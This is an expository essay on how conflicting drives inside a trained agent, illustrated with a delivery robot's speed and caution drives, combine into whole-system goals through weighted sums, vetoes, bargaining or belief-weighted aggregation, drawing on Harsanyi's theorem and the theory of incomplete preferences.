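# How conflicting drives inside a trained agent combine into goals of the whole

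## Drives, goals and ways of combining them

A trained neural network can contain parts that push its behaviour toward different ends. In a delivery robot's controller, one part may favour delivering the parcel sooner, and another may favour keeping the robot clear of people. A language model can have a tendency to give blunt answers and also a tendency to give reassuring ones. Even if each part pushes toward some end, the network as a whole may not, for example when one part pushes toward an end and another pushes against it.

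Saying that a system "wants" something here does not imply that it is conscious. A system has a whole-system goal if some end predicts its behavior across situations better than a list of its parts and what each pushes it to do. If a robot's two parts combine into one stable goal, it should trade speed against safety at about the same rate in a building it has never entered. A robot whose parts take turns controlling it has no such rate, so predicting its behavior requires knowing which part will be in charge. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI, and those concerns differ between the two robots.

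### Terms

A drive is a part or tendency of a system that pushes its behaviour toward one kind of outcome, such as a robot's pull toward its charging station when its battery runs low. It need not be a separate module. *From personas to intentions*, a research agenda on the motives of language models, uses the word in nearly the same way, for relatively stable dispositions toward certain actions or outcomes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose drives an observer can guess fairly safely because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. Which drives language models have, if any, is still contested, so a drive attributed to a network is a hypothesis until someone finds evidence for it.

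A goal does more than push an agent to act. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a goal controls behaviour rationally and combines with other goals and with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner whose goal is the Boston marathon draws up a training plan and changes it after learning that stretching prevents injuries. A desire, by contrast, may never affect behaviour, and a habit may persist after it has stopped making sense. If a rat's water is moved and the rat keeps walking to the old spot, it is acting out of habit, whereas changing course would be a sign of a goal.

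A policy is the rule that links situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For example, "stop at a red light" is part of a policy. A policy describes what an agent does, but not why.

Reward is a number that a training process attaches to what the agent has just experienced, for example +1 for reaching the cheese. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, the standard formal account treats the agent's goal as accumulating as much reward as possible. However, Abel and Ho recount a proof that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward function can express if it depends only on the latest state. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes the network during training, but that the trained network generally pursues something other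 than reward. For example, a robot trained to reach a charger that always stood by a window may end up drawn to windows.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone choosing a holiday. They like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Only the order of the numbers and the relative distances between them matter, so multiplying every number by four and adding one would represent the same preferences.

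Such a function requires complete preferences, which rank every pair of options as better, worse or exactly equal, as the holidaymaker's ranking of the three cities does. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse. An unranked pair differs from a tie. Someone exactly indifferent between two job offers will take whichever comes with an extra ten dollars, but someone who cannot rank the offers will usually still be unable to rank them after ten dollars is added to one.

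Incoherent preferences contradict one another. The encyclopedia's example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Whether incomplete preferences also lead to losses is disputed. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth denied that they do, but he retracted the denial in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

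### Speed and caution

Suppose the delivery robot must get past a busy corridor. It can drive through at full speed (option x), drive through at walking pace (y), or take a long detour around the building (z). It has a speed drive and a caution drive. The numbers below measure how strongly each drive favours each option.

| Option | Speed drive | Caution drive | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
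| x: corridor, full speed | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| y: corridor, walking pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| z: detour | 0 | 10 | 5 |

What the robot does depends on its combination rule, the procedure that turns the pushes of several drives into one action.

The most familiar rule is to take a weighted sum of the drives' scores. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Lee, Kondor and Ngo model a network's internal tendencies as small agents. They describe the weighted sum as the established way to aggregate utilities in welfare economics, where its best-known support is a theorem of John Harsanyi's. If the speed drive has weight *w* and the caution drive has weight 1 − *w*, option x scores 10*w*, option z scores 10(1 − *w*), and option y scores 6 whatever the weights. With equal weights, y wins with 6 against 5 for each of the others. Option x overtakes it only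 if *w* exceeds 0.6, and z only if *w* falls below 0.4. Between these values, the robot chooses an option that neither drive ranks first, and an observer who knew nothing about the drives could reasonably credit it with a goal of its own, such as prompt delivery without collisions.

The agent has to sum the values of outcomes before it chooses an action. Abel and Ho show why with the example of a rat that has two goals. One is to get a big cheese and a small blue one off to one side, and the other is to get the same big cheese and a small pink one off to the other side. If the rat averages the best routes for the two goals, it may walk straight ahead and miss both small cheeses. If it combines the goals first and then plans a route, it collects all three cheeses. Similarly, a robot that averaged the steering commands for "corridor" and "detour" could steer into the wall between them.

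A second difficulty is scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utility numbers do not allow comparisons between agents, and the same holds for drives if choices are the only evidence about them. If the speed drive's values are rewritten as 100, 60 and 0, it favours exactly the same options and lotteries as before, but the equally weighted sum now gives x 50, y 33 and z 5, so x wins. Equal weights therefore have no meaning until the drives share a common unit. A network's architecture may provide one. Many networks end by computing a logit for each possible output, a score that they convert into a probability. If two drives both add to the logits, their contributions are in the same unit.

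Under a rule that gives control to the stronger drive, the robot takes x or z. It never takes y, because y is each drive's second choice. We can't tell from these numbers which drive is stronger, since each drive's best and worst options differ by the same amount, 10. That must depend on something else, perhaps the charge left in the battery or the number of people in the corridor. If the drives bid for control, it depends on the size of their bids.

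A veto rule allows a change only if it lowers no drive's score. If the robot starts on x, the speed drive would lose 4 points from a switch to y and 10 from a switch to z, so the robot stays on x. From z, the caution drive blocks both alternatives. From y, the speed drive blocks z and the caution drive blocks x. The robot therefore keeps whichever option it started with. If x then improves slightly, to 11 for the speed drive and 1 for the caution drive, a robot already on x accepts the improved version because both drives gain, but a robot on y still refuses it. This refusal is characteristic of incomplete preferences, and *Why Subagents?* argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles.

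The two drives could also toss a coin, choosing x on heads and z on tails. Each drive would then have an equal chance of getting 10 or 0, an expected 5, while y would give each of them 6 for certain. Changing either drive's scale would not affect this comparison, because each drive's options are compared only with one another. Lee and colleagues reach a related result. They treat each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and score it by the logarithm of the probabilities it assigns. Mixing the distributions in proportion to their weights amounts to picking a dictator at random, and under such a mixture no member can gain unless another loses.

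A coalition is a set of drives that each do better by acting together than alone. The two drives here can form one around y, because y is better for both than the toss. The terms they can agree on depend on what each would get without a deal. If the coin is loaded so that the speed drive wins three times in four, its expected value without a deal rises to 7.5. Option y gives it only 6, so an agreement would have to include some chance of x.

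Finally, an observer can leave out the drives and describe the robot as one agent whose utility function takes the context as an input. This agent ranks x highest in an empty corridor and z highest in a crowded one. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher John Broome advises resolving apparent contradictions of this kind by including the context in the description of each option. "Full speed past nobody" and "full speed past a school class" are then different options, and the conflict disappears. The danger is that this method is too permissive, because if "context" includes whichever option the robot already holds, even the veto robot can be described as a single agent with coherent preferences.

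| View | Prediction for the robot |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of drives | It takes y until the speed drive's weight rises above 0.6 or falls below 0.4 |
| A veto for every drive | It keeps the option it already holds, even after a small improvement to another |
| Competition or bidding for control | It takes x or z and never y |
| Bargaining coalition | It takes y while each drive would expect less than 6 without a deal |
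| Single context-sensitive agent | Its choice changes with the context, and the same context brings the same choice |

### Mechanism and description

A robot that takes y could be computing a sum or carrying out a bargain. It could also be a single agent that likes walking pace, or a veto robot that happened to start on y. It is easy to confuse two questions about such a robot. The first is about mechanism, or what inside the network turns several pushes into one action. The second is about which description best predicts the behaviour. A single-agent description has one set of beliefs and one utility function, while a committee description has several drives and a rule for combining them.

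A network that adds the outputs of two separable parts may still be easiest to predict as one agent with one goal, and a network with no separable parts might behave just like a committee with vetoes. A reader made a similar point in the discussion under *Why Subagents?*, objecting that people who speak of a mind made of subagents mean something more substantial than incomplete preferences. The reply accepted the difference between behaving like a committee and being built as one, and conjectured that evolution would rarely produce the behaviour without the architecture. This conjecture concerns evolved systems, so it leaves open whether gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, has the same tendency.

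MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is purely descriptive. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing one helps to predict its behaviour. They take a candidate utility function, find the most random policy that achieves each level of success, and measure how much better the best of these policies predicts the actual behaviour than chance does. For example, a mouse that must go left or right might head for the cheese four times in five. The best-fitting policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a fair coin, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. So does one that always runs away from it, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. The calculation uses only the policy, so a mouse with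 ten conflicting drives gets the same score as a mouse with one if the two behave alike.

Economists have argued for decades over whether preferences merely re-describe behaviour or are real states of the agent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the second view. They argue that two theories can agree on every choice a person will make and still differ in what they claim about the person. They add that the evidence open to a science grows as its instruments improve. If a preference is nothing more than a choice, every agent that has to choose automatically has complete preferences, and the veto robot's reluctance to trade cannot count as a gap in its ranking. It can count as a gap only if preferences are states that underlie choices.

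There is also a practical reason to look behind a network's choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result that behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal if the agent is an optimal maximiser and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer sees everything and can design the environments at will. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. But researchers can open a network and change it, which economists cannot do with a shopper. For example, two robots might both choose y, one by an equally weighted sum and the other by a bargain with the fair coin toss as the fallback. If researchers halve the caution drive's weight in the sum, the speed drive's share rises to two thirds and the first robot switches to x. The second robot has no such weight,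 so it stays on y until someone changes what its drives would get without a deal.

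## A weighted sum of drives

If drives combine by a weighted sum, the network as a whole has one goal, a compromise with the same weights in every situation. The main theoretical reason to expect such a goal comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that when an observer ranks social policies on behalf of many people, under rather weak conditions the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The argument doesn't depend on the parties being people, so it applies equally to a delivery robot's speed and caution drives.

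### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, such as a coin toss between the corridor and the detour. It assumes that each drive, and also the whole, satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- If it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
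- Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into A and B does not change which of them it prefers.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad.

The theorem also assumes Pareto indifference: whenever every drive is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. For two drives, it follows that

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + *b*

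where *W* is the utility function of the whole, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are those of the drives, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights, and *b* is a constant that affects no choice.

A short argument shows why the utilities add. Let each drive's utility run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and write (*s*, *c*) for an outcome with utility *s* for the speed drive and *c* for the caution drive. Set *W*(0, 0) to 0. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (*s*, *c*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other gives (*s*, 0) on heads and (0, *c*) on tails. In both tosses, the speed drive has an even chance of *s* or 0, and the caution drive has an even chance of *c* or 0. Both drives are indifferent between the tosses, so the whole must be too, and therefore *W*(*s*, *c*) = *W*(*s*, 0) + *W*(0, *c*).

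The speed drive is also indifferent between getting *s* for certain and a gamble that gives its best outcome with probability *s* and its worst otherwise. If the caution drive gets 0 either way, it is indifferent too, so *W*(*s*, 0) = *s* × *W*(1, 0). Likewise, *W*(0, *c*) = *c* × *W*(0, 1). The whole's utility is therefore *s* × *W*(1, 0) + *c* × *W*(0, 1), where the weights are the whole's utilities when one drive is completely satisfied and the other not at all.

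This argument, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, needs outcomes in which each drive can do well or badly regardless of how the others do, such as full speed with nobody nearby. They report that Harsanyi's proof relied on this assumption without stating it, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the original proof as mistaken. Later proofs do without the assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. For example, if two drives have identical utilities, only their total weight affects behaviour.

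Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. A robot with a weight of 1 on speed and −1 on caution satisfies it, yet would steer toward people whenever doing so took no extra time. A stronger condition, semistrong Pareto, rules this out by requiring the whole to rate A at least as high as B whenever every drive does. The weights then cannot be negative, but one can still be zero, which would leave the other drive in sole control. Strict Pareto adds that if at least one drive prefers A and none prefers B, the whole prefers A. This allows a representation in which every weight is positive. The strict condition is less demanding for drives than for citizens, because a part that never moved the robot toward any outcome would hardly count as a drive.

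Real systems will not meet these conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if the violations are small, the whole's utility function is still close to a weighted sum of the drives' utilities. For example, suppose the whole may prefer B to A even when every drive rates A at least as high as B, but never by more than 0.4 on its own utility scale. Its utility function is then within 0.2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights. The whole and the drives must still satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

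A larger violation can mean that the list of drives is incomplete. Nascimento discusses a case in which two parties have exactly opposite preferences and the whole cares about something to which both are indifferent. If one drive favours the corridor, another opposes it, and neither distinguishes between two detours, a robot that always takes the longer detour has some further goal that no weighting of the two known drives can approximate.

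Some critics deny that the whole must satisfy the axioms. Mongin and Pivato recount an objection by Peter Diamond, who compared giving a benefit to one person for certain with tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. An equally weighted sum ranks the two policies equally, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance. For the robot, full speed and the detour each score 5, so the corresponding choice is between full speed for certain and a coin toss between the two. Fairness to people matters, but it is hard to see why a robot should have to give its caution drive a fair chance.

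Without the completeness axiom, an agent can be modelled by a set of utility functions, and it prefers A to B only if every function ranks A higher. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites a result that, under a Pareto condition, each function in the whole's set is still a weighted sum of functions belonging to the parts. There may be several such sums, in which case the whole has no single compromise utility.

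### One reward, one gradient

Harsanyi's premises describe a well-organised agent, and a network might not be one. The usual argument that it will become one is that any other arrangement is wasteful. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI around humanity's considered wishes. The post argues that if the AI does not maximise a weighted sum, it can make a choice that is bad for everyone.

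Suppose the delivery robot gives up 3 points of speed for 1 point of caution in the lobby, and 3 points of caution for 1 point of speed in the loading bay. If it reversed both choices, each drive would gain 3 points in one place and lose 1 in the other, for a net gain of 2. A robot that trades speed against caution at the same rate everywhere avoids this loss.

Training puts some pressure on a network to avoid it too. In reinforcement learning, the training process estimates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect a single number, the expected reward. These estimates make up the gradient, which the process uses to adjust all the parameters together. Neither the speed part nor the caution part gets a separate reward. Suppose the reward is 2 points for each minute saved and −6 for each near miss. If a robot's choice saves one minute but causes an extra near miss,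 the robot loses 4 points overall. Training will then tend to change the parameters that led to that choice, whichever part they are in.

This supports a consistent trade-off in the situations that training covers, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. If the robot always takes the option with the highest score, any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads it through the busy corridor at walking pace and earns the same reward. Training in that corridor therefore doesn't favor any of those weights over the others, although they may lead to different actions elsewhere. Two parts that were never active together in training may also have no consistent trade-off between them when a new building activates both. Because gradient descent proceeds by small steps, it can also stop at an arrangement that no small change improves, even if a large change would.

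A single reward also doesn't have to produce a single goal. Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without becoming its target applies to each part of the reward separately. A reward for avoiding people might create a drive toward empty rooms, and the agent would then trade off speed against empty rooms. Some designers make the trade-offs additive by summing the values that separately trained parts of an agent assign to each action. For networks not built that way, including language models, researchers have to measure whether the trade-offs are additive.

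### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the size of the weights, which is a serious gap in ethics. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights need not be equal and that different observers might use different ones. He later chose units of utility that made the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from a condition stronger than Pareto indifference.

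The problem is easier for a trained network, because nobody has to justify the weights. Training sets them, and an experimenter can try to measure them. If the experimenter knows the drives' scores and finds that a robot is indifferent between full speed and walking pace, its speed weight must be 0.6, the weight at which those two options tie.

That one measurement predicts choices the robot has not yet faced. A new route that scores 7 for speed and 5 for caution has a weighted score of 6.2, against 6 for walking pace, so the robot should prefer the new route. It should refuse a route that scores 4 for speed and 8 for caution, because the weighted score is 5.6. If the robot does otherwise, no fixed pair of weights explains its behaviour. A defender of the view could reply that the weights vary with the surroundings, but the view would then make predictions only if the defender specified how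 they vary before seeing the choices.

### Whether drives share a unit

When the speed drive's scores were rewritten as 100, 60 and 0, the equally weighted sum favored full speed instead of walking pace. Such rescaling is a problem for equal weights but not for Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem's weights also convert between units. If the speed drive's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when its scores rise tenfold, the three options still score 5, 6 and 5. Nascimento notes that the same is true of approximate sums. In any units, it is meaningful to ask how much speed the robot will give up for a given gain in caution.

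Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons between the parties. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought it did, while Richard Jeffrey thought that such comparisons could be derived from it. They hold that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. On their account, the weights convert each party's utility into value for the whole, and adding the parties' own goods directly would be like adding lengths to masses. These weights are enough to predict a network's choices, which depend only on the rate at which the network trades one party's utility for another's.

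The difficulty also arises when researchers measure drives inside the agent, for example by how strongly a group of artificial neurons responds. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that such utilities need not measure how intense a preference is or how well off someone is. Similarly, the activity of a group of neurons need not be proportional to the utility of the drive it serves.

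Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show what can happen when utility is not proportional to well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, the total is the same as when one has 10 and the other has none. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the even split gives the higher total utility, about 4.5 against 3.2. Similarly, a robot might prefer an option on which both drives measure 5 to one on which they measure 10 and 0, and still be maximising a sum of utilities.

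In that case, though, the robot must also be averse to risk within each drive, preferring a guaranteed 5 to a coin toss between 10 and 0. An experimenter can check this by offering the robot gambles that affect only one drive. If the robot favours compromise between its drives but is indifferent to risk within each of them, the square-root explanation fails.

### Drives with different beliefs

So far, both drives have relied on the same forecast. Their forecasts may differ if the part that favours speed makes its own prediction of whether the corridor will clear. Mongin and Pivato present a theorem about two parties that differ in both their utilities and their probabilities but agree on at least one choice. A whole made of these parties cannot both follow expected-utility theory with probabilities of its own and respect every preference they share.

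They attribute the problem to parties agreeing for opposite reasons. Suppose one party assigns a probability of 0.6 to state 1, and the other assigns 0.6 to state 2. A plan gives each party 20 in the state it considers more likely and takes away 10 in the other. Each expects to gain 8, so both favour the plan, but their forecasts cannot both be right.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what a policy must do to be Pareto-optimal by the parties' own forecasts, meaning that no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Splitting it gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green,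 each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that applies fixed weights to their utilities only after seeing the cake cannot carry out this policy. If its weight on Alice is between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake whatever the colour. Above two thirds, it always gives the whole cake to Alice, and below one third, always to Bob.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy instead multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. The policy also judges how well an action would serve each party by that party's own beliefs. Weight therefore shifts toward the parties that predicted the observations better. When the parties share the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

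To see how quickly the weights can move, suppose the speed and caution drives start with equal weight. Each round, the speed drive gives some event a probability of 0.6 and the caution drive gives it 0.5. When the event happens, the ratio of the speed drive's weight to the caution drive's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the event happens in 60% of rounds, the ratio after 50 rounds is 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 2.74, which gives the speed drive about 73% of the weight.

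| Rounds | Times the event happened | Speed drive's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 55% |
| 50 | 30 | 73% |
| 100 | 60 | 88% |
| 200 | 120 | 98% |

The event can be unrelated to the corridor, such as whether the morning post arrives before nine. After 25 rounds with 15 early deliveries, the speed drive has 62% of the weight, and a robot that used to cross the busy corridor at walking pace now crosses it at full speed. If the post had come early only half the time, the speed drive's weight would have fallen to 26% after 50 rounds, and the robot would take the detour. A small but lasting difference in forecasting skill can thus bring the system close to capture by one drive.

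An observer might conclude that the robot's goal had changed, although it had followed the same policy from the start. Critch and Russell show that this policy is also optimal for a single agent that is unsure which party's model of the world is true and would adopt the utility function of whichever party is right. The robot can therefore still be described as a single agent, but one whose values depend on its beliefs.

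It is doubtful how far Critch and Russell's result applies to trained networks. In their model, the parties know each other's beliefs and agree on a policy in advance, each judging it by its own forecast. There is no such agreement between drives, and training scores a network on what actually happens. A network could often earn more reward by combining the information its parts have detected before weighing their goals.

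An example from Mongin and Pivato shows why the parts have to pool their evidence. In a version adapted to the robot, a person is behind one of three doors, with initial probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One part detects that the person isn't behind the third door, and another detects that the person isn't behind the first. Each part now gives the middle door a probability of about 4%, and so does the average of their forecasts. But the two detections together leave only the middle door. If both drives then rely on that shared conclusion, their beliefs are no longer a reason for the weights to shift.

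## A veto for every drive

A weighted sum ranks every pair of options, but a veto rule leaves some pairs unranked because the system changes course only when no drive counts the change as a loss. Wentworth argued for describing agents this way in *Why Subagents?*. Economists had worked out much of the mathematics decades earlier.

### The pizza committee

Wentworth's example is an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to either alone. If it has a pizza with one topping, it won't swap it for a pizza with the other.

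These preferences form a graph. Plain cheese is at the bottom, pepperoni and mushroom are side by side above it, and the pizza with both toppings is at the top. Arrows run from plain cheese to each single-topping pizza, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers pizza B to pizza A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

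A committee of two would have the same preferences if every swap needed the consent of both members:

| Pizza | Member who likes pepperoni | Member who likes mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. If pepperoni had a higher number than mushroom, the agent would swap mushroom for pepperoni, and if it had a lower number, the agent would make the opposite swap. If the numbers were equal, a few cents would make the agent swap in either direction. Some assignments of numbers still match every preference the agent does have, such as 0 for plain cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. He objects that it treats the lack of a preference between pepperoni and mushroom as a hidden preference, although their numbers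 could just as well be reversed.

A trader can't drain the committee's money through a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with. Suppose both members also value money, though less than their favourite topping. No swap they accept leaves either of them worse off, so no series of such swaps does. Ending up with the original pizza and less money would leave both worse off, so at least one of them would refuse one of the swaps before that happened.

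Wentworth extends the argument to agents whose preferences depend on their history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" count as separate states. The traveller can never swap one of these states for the other, so his preferences have a gap between them. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, in which every trader can refuse a trade. The distribution of wealth among the traders affects what the market does next, even when prices are the same. A market therefore generally has no utility function, even if every trader has one.

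### How many members the committee needs

The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of complete rankings whose agreement reproduces them. Each ranking can stand for one committee member. The pizza preferences have an order dimension of two. From worst to best, one ranking is plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and the other is plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both. They agree on everything except the order of the middle pair. One ranking isn't enough, because it would have to put one topping above the other.

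Adding olives, and a member who likes them, raises the number of rankings needed to three. The committee won't swap pepperoni alone for mushrooms and olives, so at least one ranking must put pepperoni alone higher. That ranking can't also put mushrooms alone above pepperoni and olives. If it did, it would go in a circle, with pepperoni and olives above pepperoni, pepperoni above mushrooms and olives, mushrooms and olives above mushrooms, and mushrooms above pepperoni and olives. There are three such deadlocks, one for each topping, and each needs its own ranking. In the same way, ten toppings need ten rankings.

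If the number of options is finite and the preferences don't run in a circle, some committee will reproduce those preferences. Finding the smallest such committee can be hard. Checking whether two rankings are enough is quick, but for three or more the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method for large graphs.

The order dimension gives at best a lower limit on the number of vetoing drives. The delivery robot's three options need only two rankings, one from full speed down to the detour and one in reverse. A hundred options with no preferences between them would also need only two, so a robot with five drives could have an order dimension of two.

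### Utility functions that must all agree

Rankings of pizzas don't cover lotteries, such as a coin toss between full speed and the detour. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory of lotteries that parallels the standard one but allows gaps in the agent's preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) write in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that Aumann considered all the standard axioms implausible as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He gave conditions under which some utility function assigns A a higher number than B whenever the agent prefers A. As with Wentworth's weak utility, a higher number doesn't imply a preference, so the function doesn't show where the gaps are.

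A set of functions can show them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem that McCarthy and colleagues restate. It drops completeness from the four axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem and replaces the last of them, which rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes, with a continuity condition: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries that the sequences approach. There is then a set *U* of utility functions such that

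*A* ≽ *B* if and only if E[*u*(*A*)] ≥ E[*u*(*B*)] for every *u* in *U*

where *A* ≽ *B* means that the agent finds lottery *A* at least as good as lottery *B*, and E[*u*(*A*)] is the expected utility of *A* according to *u*. If *U* contains a single function, this is ordinary expected-utility theory. If it contains several and they disagree about *A* and *B*, the pair is unranked.

For the delivery robot, *U* contains one function for speed and one for caution, and they rank every pair of its three options in opposite orders, but the robot does have preferences about some lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives full speed with probability *p* and otherwise the detour. Its expected value is 10*p* for the speed drive and 10(1 − *p*) for the caution drive. Walking pace, worth 6 to each, is at least as good for both when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the robot would give up any such lottery for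 it. If *p* is 0.7, the lottery is worth 7 to the speed drive, which is more than 6, so that drive blocks the switch.

If a change leaves neither drive worse off, it doesn't lower any weighted sum of the two with nonnegative weights. The veto robot therefore acts like a robot that checks every such pair of weights and moves only if none of the weighted sums would fall. So a third drive toward some fixed mixture of speed and caution would never block a move that the other two had accepted, and nobody could detect it from the robot's choices.

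The veto rule also needs no common unit, because multiplying the speed scores by ten doesn't turn a gain into a loss.

A system in which every drive has a veto has only a partial goal. It moves toward whatever all its drives favour. Once every available change would leave at least one drive less satisfied, an observer can't predict which option the system will have from any goal of the whole, and has to know where it started.

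### Why the system stays where it is

The formula doesn't imply that an agent will keep what it has. It leaves some pairs of options unranked, and an agent could choose between those at random. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) added the missing assumption that there is a status quo and that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it. Bewley called this assumption inertia and says explicitly that it is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it.

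In Bewley's theory, gaps in preference come from uncertainty. A person has one utility function but considers many probability distributions possible, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 50%. They will buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains only if it costs less than 30 cents, and sell it only for more than 50 cents. At any price in between, they do nothing. Bewley cites experiments that tend to confirm such a spread for insurance against events of vague probability, but notes that the spread has several other possible explanations.

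Without inertia, an agent can end up with an option that all its drives rank below the one it started with. Suppose the robot starts with an improved version of full speed, worth 11 to the speed drive and 1 to the caution drive. It has no preference between this and walking pace, so it might switch to walking pace. It also has no preference between walking pace and ordinary full speed, so it might switch again. It would end up with 10 and 0, which is worse for both drives than where it began. Inertia prevents this because the robot would not make the first switch.

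The robot's preferences are incomplete, though an observer who saw only its two switches might call them incoherent. The robot prefers neither option in an unranked pair, and its switches served no aim. Bewley argues that such erratic choices don't make a person irrational, because we need not assume the person is pursuing a goal in making them. The stamp collector, by contrast, prefers each stamp to the one before, and no committee with vetoes can reproduce her preferences. Each exchange would have to benefit at least one member and harm none, so after a full circle some member would have to rate stamp A above itself.

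Some agents protect every drive and still have complete preferences. A robot could judge each option by the lower of its two scores. That score is 0 for full speed, 6 for walking pace and 0 for the detour, so the robot would choose walking pace whichever option it started from. Bewley contrasts his theory with a similar rule by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, under which people judge a gamble by the lowest of its expected values. People who follow that rule would readily buy insurance that people with inertia would turn down.

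### Three predictions

If the veto rule governs a network, its choice should depend on where it starts. Researchers could test this by putting the robot on each of the three routes in turn and offering it the other two. A robot that follows the veto rule stays on its starting route every time, while one that maximises a fixed weighted sum ends up on the same route wherever it starts, barring ties. The test requires the network to have something that counts as its current option, such as a route under way or a draft that a language model has already written.

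A habit or a penalty for switching could also keep an agent in place, so the more informative prediction is that **a small bonus doesn't break the deadlock**. Suppose a robot weights its two drives equally and loses 2 points for any change. Walking pace scores 6, so the robot switches to full speed only if that scores more than 8. Raising the value of full speed to the speed drive above 16 is enough, even if the caution drive still gives it 0. The veto robot doesn't switch for a bonus of this kind, however large. It switches only once the caution drive also gives full speed at least 6.

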